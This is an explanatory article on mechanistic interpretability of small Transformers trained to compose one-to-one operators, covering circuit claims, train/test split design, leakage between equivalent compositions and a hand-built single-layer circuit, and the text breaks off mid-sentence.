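# Mechanistic analysis of small Transformers trained to compose bijective operators

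## Setting up the task: small Transformers, operators and the reasons for using bijections

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. One common method is to train a small network on an artificial task with a known solution, then look for that solution in the network's weights and activations. In the work described here, the task is to compose functions, called operators. A prompt names one or more operators and gives an input, and a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has to output the result of applying the operators in the order named. The operators are mostly bijections, meaning that each sends no two elements of a set to the same element and reaches every element, so another function can undo it.

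Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard version of the task in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. They asked whether a Transformer learns to combine functions or only memorizes the combinations in its training data. This is hard to answer for a large language model because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained.

### A four-symbol example

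Take the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. Operator A adds 1 modulo 4, so 3 goes to 0. Operator B swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 and 3 alone.

| Input | A | B | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On input 0, "B then A" gives 2 and "A then B" gives 0, so order matters. (Mathematicians write "B then A" as A∘B, with the operator applied first on the right.) Both orders give 1 after the first step and differ only after the second. On input 2 both orders give the same result, so a test that used only this input could not show whether a network applies the operators in the correct order.

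A network can get the right-hand column right by looking up B and then A, or by storing the column as a separate table and never computing an intermediate value. Both methods give the same outputs. Researchers can distinguish them by testing the network on combinations that were absent from training and by examining its computation.

### Inside a small Transformer

A Transformer works on tokens, the units that make up its input. In the example, each operator name and each symbol is one token, so the prompt "B A 0" has three. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which has 120 entries in the main model of Ramesh and colleagues. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication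 channel, which does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h is the residual stream before the layer, and one leaves out the normalization steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Under these equations, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's attention and MLP outputs, so a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to an answer.

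Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. To find how strongly position t draws on position s, the head takes the dot product of the query at t and the key at s and divides it by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In GPT-type models, a mask restricts s to t and earlier positions. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at t. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Researchers can study these two functions separately.

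The MLP applies the same weights to each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

In an operator task, the tokens A and 0 sit at different positions, and the MLP has no access to other positions, so attention has to bring their information together. Adding it up is not enough, as the four-symbol example shows. Suppose the score of each output were a fixed contribution from the operator token plus a fixed contribution from the data token, and let d(y) be the amount by which A favours output y more than B does. On input 1, A must give 2 and B must give 0, which requires d(2) > d(0). Input 2 requires d(3) > d(2), and input 3 requires d(0) > d(3). These three conditions cannot all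 hold. Some nonlinear step must therefore combine operator and symbol, and the MLP is the obvious place for it. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that attention selects the operator and the MLP applies it.

### What a circuit claim asserts

A circuit is the subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units, and whose edges represent the flow of information. For example, a circuit claim about the prompt "A 0" might be that one head copies the operator's identity to the data token's position, the MLP in the same layer turns the pair (A, 0) into the symbol 1, and the rest of the network contributes nothing important.

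This claim names the parts of the network that cause the answer, so it predicts what will happen when someone removes or alters them. That makes it much stronger than the observation that the network answers correctly, and also stronger than the observation that a probe, a simple readout applied to internal activations, can recover "A" at the position of the 0.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses three criteria for such claims. A circuit is faithful if its behaviour matches that of the whole model. It is complete if removing any set K of its components from both the circuit C and the full model M leaves the two with similar performance, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. Suppose the network has a spare head that also copies the operator, and the researcher overlooked it. Removing the known head then ruins the circuit but hardly affects the model, and the difference reveals the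 omission. A circuit is minimal if every component in it makes a real difference in at least one such test. Without this criterion, the whole network would always qualify as an explanation of itself, since it is always faithful and complete.

Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic explanations often identify a genuine causal path but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. In a model with one layer and a few heads, a researcher can check the alternatives one by one, which is a large part of the appeal of small models.

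### Why researchers use artificial tasks

A set of tables and the instruction to apply them in order completely specify the operator task, whereas nobody has written such a specification for how a language model should summarize a letter. The researcher can therefore work out the correct intermediate values for every prompt and search for them in the activations. This does not reveal which algorithm the network uses, as the stored-column example shows, but it keeps the list of candidates short and explicit.

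The researcher also controls the data. Ramesh and colleagues mention two problems with pretrained language models that their set-up avoids. A correct answer may come from memory, and a prompt in ordinary language may fail to elicit the ability being tested, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks it. An operator token specifies the task unambiguously. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) adds that narrow synthetic objectives remove the confounding effects of complex linguistic structure.

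Small Transformers are easier to experiment on and to inspect. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) draws on more than 1,700 training runs, which would be infeasible with a frontier model. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) inspected a two-layer Transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on addition modulo 59. The prompt states the numbers either directly or through variables, as in "c = 1". (With one number held fixed, such an addition is a bijection of the same type as operator A.) They omitted the first layer's MLP, the bias terms and the normalization to make the circuit easier to find. They then isolated the few matrices they believed performed the addition and ran those alone, which gave the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs of numbers. They analyzed only one training run in detail but expect the result to hold for others.

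*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* argues that circuits in large pretrained models may be overly complex because those models face many tasks at once, and that training on one task produces a simpler mechanism. If so, the simpler mechanism is easier to understand, but it may differ from the one in a large model.

### Why one-to-one operators

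The only reason Ramesh and colleagues give for their choice of operators is that both families are groups under composition. This means that applying any two operators from a family in succession is equivalent to applying a single operator from the same family. Each family also contains an operator that changes nothing (the identity) and, for each operator, one that undoes it. In the four-symbol example, "B then A" is again one of the 24 one-to-one tables on four symbols. A chain of five operators is therefore equivalent to a single operator of the same type, and the experimenter can lengthen the chain without introducing a new type of function.

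Closure alone is not a reason to prefer bijections, because composing any maps from a set to itself gives another map from that set to itself. Composing bijections also keeps distinct inputs distinct, which composing other maps may not.

Suppose the input is equally likely to be any of n symbols. Every output of a bijection comes from exactly one input, so each symbol also has probability 1/n at every intermediate step and in the final output, however many operators are composed. A model that ignores the input can therefore be right only one time in n.

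Unlike bijections, random maps without the one-to-one restriction tend to reduce the number of reachable symbols as they are composed. Suppose a map sends each of ten symbols to one of the ten at random, independently of the others. A given symbol receives none of the ten inputs with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so on average 10 × (1 − 0.349) ≈ 6.5 symbols remain reachable. If m symbols are reachable before the next random map, about 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ) are reachable after it. Putting each average back into the formula gives roughly 5.0 symbols after two maps, 4.1 after three, 3.5 after four and 3.1 after five, though working with averages slightly overstates the later figures. A model could learn which three or so symbols a given chain can produce, always answer with the most frequent of them, and be right about a third of the time or more, whereas the same strategy would be right a tenth of the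 time under bijections.

Bijections also preserve errors. They map different symbols to different symbols, so a wrong intermediate value always leads to a wrong answer if the later steps are correct. Under the random maps above, two different symbols merge with probability 1/10 at each step. A mistake in the first of five steps would therefore disappear during the remaining four in 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of cases, and the score would overstate the network's accuracy on the first step.

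The condition about later steps matters because two errors can cancel. On the prompt "A then B" with input 0, a network could arrive at 2 instead of 1, then wrongly send 2 to 0, and still give the right answer. A network that has memorized the whole column has no intermediate step that could go wrong. So a right answer doesn't show how the network reached it, although a wrong answer reliably indicates an error somewhere.

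### From table lookup to the standard task

The use of bijections predates the work on Transformers. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, introduced table lookup composition to test recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a sequence one element at a time. Their operators were one-to-one tables on the eight strings of three bits. They drew eight tables at random from the 8! = 40,320 possible ones and formed all 64 ordered pairs. Every table maps the eight strings to the same eight strings, so any output is a valid input for the next table. They deliberately chose random tables, which have no pattern, so that a network could learn them only by rote. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (2018), which reused the task, explains that the only difficulty is then inferring the compositional structure.

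Liška and colleagues had their networks write out the intermediate result before the final one, although they report stable results without this step. Only about 2% of the 50,000 networks exceeded 80% accuracy on withheld inputs.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, kept the eight symbols and changed the rules about which combinations training leaves out. They also found a use for the one-to-one property in the analysis. For any output symbol and any operator, exactly one input leads to that output. They could therefore take the symbol 6, collect the internal vector that each operator produces when its result is 6, and compare the vectors. In a run that failed to generalize, the vectors for 6 fell into two clusters that matched the two groups of operators kept apart in training. The network had two internal versions of one symbol. (Readers of these papers should watch the notation: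 Csordás and colleagues write "d a b 3" for a prompt in which b acts first, whereas the other two teams list the operators in order of application.)

Ramesh and colleagues moved from single symbols to strings. Each input has six data tokens, drawn at random with replacement from an alphabet of ten, so there are a million possible strings. The operators come from two families.

| Family | Effect on the string | Number of operators | Example: 3 1 4 1 5 9 becomes |
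|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol bijections | replace every symbol according to one fixed table | 10! = 3,628,800 | 4 2 5 2 6 0 (add 1 modulo 10) |
| Position permutations | reorder the symbols without changing them | 6! = 720 | 9 5 1 4 1 3 (reverse the string) |

The order of application generally matters for two operators from the same family, but not for two from different families. For example, adding 1 and then reversing gives the same string as reversing and then adding 1, because adding 1 changes the symbols themselves and reversing changes only their positions.

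A single training example usually reveals only part of an operator, so the network has to learn each operator from many examples. Six random draws from ten symbols contain 10 × (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 4.7 different symbols on average, which is fewer than half of the entries in a symbol bijection's table. Only about 15% of strings consist of six different symbols. The rest repeat at least one symbol, so at least two position permutations give the same result.

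A prompt consists of the operator tokens, usually five but two in some experiments, followed by the six data tokens. One of the available operators is the identity, so a prompt with five operator slots can also express a shorter chain. The model then answers in one of two formats. In the step-by-step format, it writes out the string after each operator, which takes thirty tokens for a chain of five. In the direct format, it writes only the six tokens of the final string. In the small example, "B A 0" continues with "1 2" in the step-by-step format and with "2" in the direct format.

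The choice of format changes what the network has to compute internally. When it writes out each intermediate string, it needs to apply only one operator at a time, and any error appears in the output. In the direct format, the layers have to compute the whole chain before the first output token appears. Because the output shows no intermediate values, the fact that bijections preserve errors is most useful in this format.

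Ramesh and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token on 100,000 such sequences. The main model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and they also trained a single-layer model to inspect attention. They tested each combination of operators on 1,000 inputs and counted the share of correct tokens in the final string. A blind guess scores 10% when the chain consists of symbol bijections. The baseline is higher for position permutations, because a model that repeated the input symbols in random order would get 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 25% of the tokens right.

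### What the choice leaves out

Many real-world relations are many-to-one. Thousands of people share a birthplace, and 3 + 4 has the same result as 5 + 2. To handle such a relation, a network must discard information and treat different inputs alike. A task made only of bijections never requires this, so a circuit found in it provides little evidence about how networks do it.

Bijections also make it harder to tell from a probe what the network has computed. If the operators in a prompt stay fixed, the input, every intermediate value and the final answer are one-to-one relabellings of each other. For "B then A" in the four-symbol example, an intermediate value of 1 always goes with the input 0 and the answer 2. A probe trained only on "B then A" prompts could therefore "find" the intermediate value in a network that had never computed it, by translating the input or the answer. Varying the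 operators makes this harder, but decoding is still weaker evidence here than it looks, and intervening on the activations is the better test.

Bijections remove one complication. The inverse of a one-to-one map has a single correct answer for each input, as the map itself does, while the inverse of a many-to-one map can have several. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, studied how this difference affects training. The background was the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on statements in one direction often fail on the reverse question. To exclude the influence of language, he generated 40,000 source-target pairs of random eight-character strings, with K sources sharing each target. Each source has one correct target in the forward task, but each target has K equally good sources in the reverse task, so even a perfect model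 has an expected reverse loss of ln K. He subtracted this minimum and compared the remaining loss in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. He trained GPT-2 Small, a Transformer with about 124 million parameters, from random initial weights and used a network built only from MLP layers as the baseline.

| Sources per target (K) | Transformer, forward | Transformer, reverse minus floor | Gap | Gap in the MLP network |
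|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-to-one) | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The two directions match for one-to-one maps but diverge for many-to-one maps, and the divergence is much larger in the Transformer. Sahasrabudhe interprets this divergence as difficulty that causal Transformer training adds to inverse problems.

These results should be read more cautiously. At K = 1 the two directions match at a loss of 3.60, where perfect recall would give zero, so the model had learned both tasks poorly after 20 passes through the data. The losses might not match in a model that had learned both well. With the floor added back, the reverse loss is almost the same in all three rows (3.60, 3.68 and 3.65), so nearly all of the gap arises because the forward task became easier. This is expected, since a larger K leaves fewer targets to memorize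 (40,000 at K = 1, 8,000 at K = 5 and 5,000 at K = 8), and each appears more often. When training starts from GPT-2's pretrained weights, the gap shrinks to 0.06 at K = 5 and changes sign at K = 8. All the figures are training losses, and Sahasrabudhe warns against applying them to natural language.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) later found the opposite ordering in a related task. It gave the model an extra token that singles out one of the K sources, so that the reverse question again has one right answer. The forward direction then took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long to learn as the reverse. The paper attributes this to a group structure in the reverse task that the network can reuse, whereas the forward task requires it to memorize each pair separately. These results come from a single random seed, and the sequences differ in length between the two directions.

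With many-to-one maps, then, the direction of a task affects how fast a Transformer learns it, and which direction is learned faster depends on details of the set-up. Someone studying composition has good reason to exclude this effect. Sahasrabudhe's K = 1 result is some evidence that bijections exclude it, at least early in training and for a lookup table far larger than the ten-entry tables of the operator task.

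## Choosing which combinations to withhold from training

Suppose a researcher trains a network on A, B, "A then A", "A then B" and "B then B" from the four-symbol example and withholds "B then A". A network that applies the operators in turn can already compute "B then A", but one that stores a separate table for each combination has no table for it. Success on the withheld combination is therefore evidence that the network learned a rule.

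Withholding inputs instead of combinations would be a much weaker test. A symbol bijection maps each symbol of a string separately, and so does any chain of them. A network that has memorized the ten-entry table for a whole chain will therefore handle strings that were not in its training data.

Even a split by combinations can give misleading results. A withheld prompt may describe a function that the network saw in training under another description, so the network can pass by using a stored table. The training prompts may also fit several rules equally well, and a network that learned an unintended one will fail even though it has learned a rule. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from these two problems.

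### In-order and out-of-order compositions

Ramesh and colleagues gave each of the five operator slots in a prompt its own four operators. Adding the identity, which can go in any slot, gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 operators. A composition is in-order if every operator is in a slot where it belongs, and out-of-order otherwise. With five choices per slot, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 in-order compositions. If any operator can go in any slot, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 compositions, almost all out-of-order.

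Displacement is the number of slots that hold an operator from another slot. Formally, it is the Hamming distance between the list of the operators' home slots and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If a prompt swaps only the operators of slots 1 and 2, its home slots are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and its displacement is 2. The identity never counts as displaced.

The slots simulate a bias in real training text, where a skill often appears in only some of the settings where it applies. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of multiplication, which appears in web text mostly with numbers of one to three digits.

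### The step-by-step results of 2023

When the models wrote out every intermediate string, training on roughly 30 to 100 in-order compositions of symbol bijections was enough for near-perfect average accuracy on all 3,125. That average includes the trained compositions, but even 100 of them are only 3% of the total, too few to explain the result. A single-layer Transformer also reached this accuracy. Accuracy fell in very deep networks, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to optimization difficulties.

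Both the number and the choice of training compositions mattered. One model was trained only on the 21 prompts that contain at most one operator besides the identity. It learned the operators but did not generalize to the full set of chains, and it did worst on chains of four or five operators. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a model on these 21 prompts plus ten in-order compositions, and it handled nearly all 3,125 chains. Single-operator prompts never require a network to apply one operator to the output of another, which probably explains the difference.

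A model trained on 50 random in-order compositions had the opposite weakness, doing poorly on chains with few operators. Such chains are rare in a random sample, since only 20 of the 3,125 in-order prompts contain exactly one operator besides the identity.

Out-of-order compositions were harder. Models generalized to them only if the training data included some, and 100 examples gave limited success. Accuracy fell as the number of operators or the displacement grew, and no training set in the comparison led to full generalization. Ramesh and colleagues report partial generalization to nearly four million compositions, but they estimated this from samples of at most 1,000 compositions for each pairing of chain length and displacement.

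Ramesh and colleagues gave the same task to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent architecture, and trained them on 50 in-order compositions. Most of the larger LSTMs scored above 99% on the compositions they had seen, but the best score on unseen ones was 28.8%, where guessing gives 10%. So an architecture can learn little more than memorized chains from the same data that leads another to a rule. They attribute the Transformer's better generalization to attention, which can fetch the operator for the current step directly from the prompt.

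### When a new prompt names an old function

In another version of the experiment, each of the five slots could hold any of the same four operators or the identity. There are again 3,125 prompts, but the identity changes nothing, so "B, identity, A" and "B, A, identity" are the same function. Deleting the identities leaves 1,365 distinct operator sequences, which Ramesh and colleagues also report.

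| Operators besides the identity | Distinct sequences | Prompts per sequence | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| 4 | 256 | 5 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Total | 1,365 | | 3,125 |

A test prompt can therefore be new to the network even though its function appeared in training. How often this happens depends on the size of the training set. If the researcher trains on 100 randomly chosen prompts out of the 3,125, about 12% of the remaining prompts have the same operator sequence as a training prompt. If the researcher trains on 80% of the prompts, about 67% of the rest do, which is practically every remaining prompt that contains an identity.

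Different sequences can also produce the same function. In the four-symbol example, applying A four times restores the input, so "A, A, A, A, B" is equivalent to B. Only 24 one-to-one tables exist on four symbols, so chains of any length can produce at most 24 distinct functions. With random tables on ten symbols, such coincidences are rare because there are more than 3.6 million possible tables.

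In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measured how much this leakage inflates scores. They call two compositions equivalent if they give the same output on every input in a chosen set, and they control what share of test compositions have an equivalent in training. Their cleanest benchmark uses six random symbol bijections on the 26 letters. A check on 1,000 strings found no two equivalent compositions.

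Leakage matters most in the direct format, where only the final string counts. Without the identity, three-layer networks in this format got none of the unseen chains right. When Pruthi and colleagues padded prompts with identities and split those prompts at random, the score was close to perfect.

To isolate the cause, they took all 720 orders of the six operators and inserted one identity at each of the seven places, which gave 720 groups of seven equivalent prompts. They then varied how many of the test groups also had members in training, while keeping the sizes of the training and test sets constant. Accuracy rose with the share of test groups that had members in training. But the networks needed four or five of a group's seven prompts in training before they got the others right, so they did not simply ignore the identity.

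A second benchmark uses string functions such as sorting the letters, extracting the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. Chains of these functions often agree on some inputs and differ on others. Pruthi and colleagues grouped chains that agreed on as few as 1% of inputs, and accuracy rose from nearly zero with no shared groups to roughly 80% when every test group had members in training. The strictness of the grouping had a large effect on the supposedly clean split:

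| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no shared groups | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 50% of inputs | 28% | 84% |
| 95% of inputs | 84% | 91% |

Under the 95% criterion, two chains that agree on, say, half of the inputs count as unrelated, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. Checking for exact duplicates is therefore not enough to prevent leakage between the two sets when the operators are many-to-one.

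This evidence does not overturn the step-by-step results of 2023. In that format, "B, identity, A" and "B, A, identity" require different intermediate strings, so a network cannot succeed with only a stored table of final results. When every slot has its own operators, two in-order prompts also cannot reduce to the same sequence. The step-by-step networks of Pruthi and colleagues were also near-perfect on unseen chains of the trained length, with or without the identity.

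Pruthi and colleagues suggest that identity padding, together with averaging over trained and unseen compositions, also explains why direct-format accuracy in the 2023 experiments was low but not near zero. The averaging is a plausible cause, but the padding is less likely because those experiments gave each slot its own operators.

Leakage can still distort the step-by-step format when the operators are many-to-one. Networks sometimes reached the right final string through wrong intermediate strings on the string functions. Accuracy on the final string exactly matched accuracy on all the steps for the bijections, as expected, since bijections preserve errors.

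### What the training set has to cover

Removing equivalent chains does not solve the second problem, which is whether the training set contains enough evidence for the rule. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define what a learner can infer by substitution alone. Two prompt fragments are functionally k-equivalent if both appear in at least k shared contexts in the training set and the outputs agree in all of them. The k-coverage of a training set consists of all prompts reachable from a trained prompt by swapping equivalent fragments. If a learner uses no other evidence, the training data do not determine the answer to any prompt outside this set.

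The withheld pair "B then A" shows how this works. In training, "A then B" and "B then B" both turn 0 into 0, so "A applied to 0" and "B applied to 0" are interchangeable, judging by the training data. (Both give 1, though the learner never sees this value in the direct format.) Training also shows that "A then A" turns 0 into 2. Replacing "A applied to 0" with "B applied to 0" correctly predicts that "B then A" also turns 0 into 2. The same argument works for the other three inputs, so the three trained pairs determine the whole withheld column.

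One shared context is enough here because B is one-to-one, so equal results imply equal intermediate values. If B were many-to-one, different intermediate values could give the same result, and the learner would need more shared contexts to rule this out.

A later version of the work, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), tests how networks use such evidence. In the main two-step task, one random map turns two tokens into an intermediate value, and another combines this value with a third token to give the output. These maps are not one-to-one. With 50 tokens and 5,000 training examples, one shared context was enough to link the training set to every test prompt whose steps were familiar.

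In a run with 10,000 examples, GPT-2-type models learned prompts with many supporting contexts much faster than prompts with few, which still lagged after long training. Accuracy on prompts outside the coverage stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50.

Fragments with the same intermediate value also had similar internal vectors, and the vectors were more similar when the fragments shared more contexts. This fits the earlier finding by Csordás and colleagues that a network represented the symbol 6 in two different ways when two groups of operators were kept apart in training.

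Chang and colleagues also proved that, for n tokens, a learner that uses substitution and needs k shared contexts must see on the order of n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to master all combinations of familiar steps. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A three-step task had an exponent of 2.58, which fell to 1.76 when the models wrote out the intermediate values. In this format, tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent. This is consistent with the step-by-step models of 2023, which needed only a small number of compositions.

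The networks failed on one variant of the task even with nearly complete data. In this variant, the second token affects the output both through the intermediate value and directly in the second step, so two fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share this token. After 36,000 passes through 50,000 of about 61,000 possible examples, a model reached 96%, but it still represented each intermediate value separately for different second tokens. An operator chain avoids this problem because each operator token acts at only one step.

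Coverage helps explain why out-of-order prompts are difficult. If B never appears in the last slot during training, no training prompt shows what B does there, and the network cannot infer it by substitution. The network could still succeed by using the same computation for B in every slot. Chang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of generalization, and they excluded it by using different maps for the two steps. The partial success on out-of-order prompts in 2023 may be an example of this kind of generalization.

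An operator may also be rare in a slot without being absent from it. Pruthi and colleagues measure this imbalance with

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where k is now the length of the chain, Tⱼ is the operator in slot j and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D_pos is zero when each operator is equally frequent in each slot in training and in testing. A second measure compares the frequencies of neighbouring pairs.

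As D_pos grew, accuracy fell steadily in both formats. Imbalance among neighbouring pairs of bijections did little harm unless it was extreme. The step-by-step networks did well only on chain lengths close to those in training, so a failure on longer chains may reflect unfamiliar positions rather than an inability to compose.

### Initial weights and the choice between rule and memory

Two networks with the same architecture and training set can learn different solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed this in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) using anchor functions, artificial tasks in which special tokens called anchors stand for operations on a number in the sequence. Their four anchors stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, and can be combined into 16 ordered pairs. The model outputs only the final number.

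Additions and subtractions can be done in either order, so "subtract 2, then subtract 8" and the reverse pair both subtract 10. Training on one would reveal the answer to the other. To test what a network had learned, Zhang and colleagues labelled 14 pairs correctly, labelled "subtract 2, then subtract 8" as if it subtracted 6, and withheld the reverse pair. A network that has memorized the two orders as one unit will subtract 6 on the withheld pair, while one that has learned the separate operations will subtract 10.

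Small initial weights led to the rule and larger ones to the copied answer. In deep networks, still larger weights led to poor accuracy even on the trained pairs. Zhang and colleagues drew each layer's initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For each setting and random seed, they tried nine learning rates and kept the best score for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. The results therefore reflect what an initialization can produce with a favourable learning rate, and a single run may do worse.

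Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped the false label and withheld both orders in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They found three phases in GPT-2 when they varied the size of the initial weights. With the largest weights, the model failed on new data even for trained pairs. With intermediate weights, it handled new data for trained pairs but not for withheld ones, and with the smallest, it handled both. Strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also favoured the rule.

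These results limit Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion about the direct format. The 16 pairs of additions amount to ten different functions, and only the two withheld pairs subtract 10. The withheld function is therefore new by Pruthi and colleagues' standard, yet direct-format models, which gave only the final answer, got it right. Additions have a regularity that random bijections lack, so small initial weights may not be enough for a direct-format model to succeed on random bijections.

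Success on a withheld pair also does not show that the network applied the operators one after the other. In the small-weight networks of 2024, the first layer combined the number with each anchor separately, and the second layer merged the two results. This procedure works for additions, because their effects add up in any order, but it would not work for A and B in the four-symbol example. Researchers can distinguish the two procedures by altering the activations while the network processes a withheld pair.

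### The "mirage" experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. They trained models from scratch to apply two one-to-one operators to short strings of letters. L moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and R rotates the string one position to the left, so L turns APPLE into NCCYR and R turns it into PPLEA. The models used chain-of-thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. In this task, they wrote out the intermediate string before the final one.

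Accuracy was 100% on trained combinations. On new combinations of the two operators, the models got the complete output right in 0.01% of cases. Scoring the intermediate step and the answer separately gives a more detailed picture:

| Combinations in training | Test combination | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| L–L, L–R, R–L | R–R | 100% | 0.01% |
| L–R, R–L, R–R | L–L | 100% | 0.01% |
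| L–R | R–L | 0% | 100% |
| R–L | L–R | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce patterns from the training data instead of reasoning. The models do behave this way, but the split makes it almost inevitable. In the first row, every training prompt that starts with R continues with L. A network can therefore learn "after R, apply L" without reading the second operator. On R–R, this rule gives a correct first step and a wrong answer, as observed. The second row has the same gap with the operators swapped.

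In the last two rows, training contains just one combination. The operator tokens never change, so the network can fit the training data without using them. A model that always applies L and then R will write the wrong intermediate string for R–L. Its answer will still be right, because L is a symbol bijection and R a position permutation, so their order does not affect the result. A score based on answers alone would be perfect despite this error.

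Other step-by-step experiments on bijections used more varied training data and had the opposite outcome. The models of Ramesh and colleagues generalized after training on about 30 compositions of 21 operators. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on 80% of the pairs from six operators, and these were near-perfect even on unseen pairs. In these experiments, most operators had several partners, so a network could not reliably predict the next operator from the previous one.

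Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that bounds the expected test loss by the training loss plus 2BΔ plus a term for the sample size, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. When the test consists only of withheld combinations, the two distributions do not overlap, so Δ equals 1. The bound is then at least 2B, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so it does not constrain the test loss. Δ is also 1 for the unseen compositions that the 2023 models got right, so it can't be used to distinguish the successful splits from the failed ones.

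Size does not seem to explain the failures. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved alike, and so did two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning on the task. Further training with only a 0.00015 proportion of the missing data quickly fixed the failures, which suggests the models already had most of what they needed.

The experiments show that a model can write fluent steps that do not follow the prompt, and can give a right answer after wrong steps. They cannot show that a model would fail after training on many operators in varied combinations, because none of these models had such training on the task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial setting may not capture the complexity of natural language, and that they cannot fully measure how far test questions differ from the undisclosed training data of commercial models.

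### A checklist for judging a split

- Compare functions as well as prompts. After deleting identities, does any test chain match a trained chain on all inputs, or on some of them?
- If two operators can be applied in either order with the same result, are both orders on the same side of the split? Does the test also include pairs for which order matters?
- Does each operator appear in every slot where the test will use it, and with several different partners before and after it?
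- Are chain lengths the same in training and testing? If not, are the results separated by length?
- Does the reported accuracy cover unseen combinations only, and is the score for guessing given?
- In the step-by-step format, are the intermediate strings scored as well as the final one?
- Does the result hold across random seeds, initial weight scales and weight decay settings?

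## Reading the circuit that applies one operator

A single-layer Transformer can handle the step-by-step format and is small enough to inspect closely. Ramesh and colleagues claim that attention selects the operator and the MLP applies it. To support this claim, they constructed weights that solve a simplified version of the task this way, then looked for signs of the same procedure in trained networks.

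### A hand-built circuit for the four-symbol example

In the four-symbol example with the operators A and B and the identity I, each token's vector has seven entries, four for the symbols and three for the operators. The token's own entry is 1 and the others are 0, so the symbol 0 is (1, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0).

Each position also has a code, which occupies entries of its own. For a chain of two operators, two codes alternate:

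| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token in "B A 0" | B | A | 0 | first output |
| Position code | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The data token therefore shares its code with the first operator, and the first output shares its code with the second operator. The attention weight from one position to another is the dot product of their codes, which is 1 if the codes match and 0 otherwise. The value matrix keeps only the operator entries of each token. Position 3 gives weight 1 to both position 1 and itself, but it receives only B because its own vector contains no operator. Adding B to the residual stream gives (1, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0), which is the symbol 0 plus the operator B.

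The MLP has 12 hidden units, one for each pair of an operator and a symbol. The unit for operator F and symbol x computes

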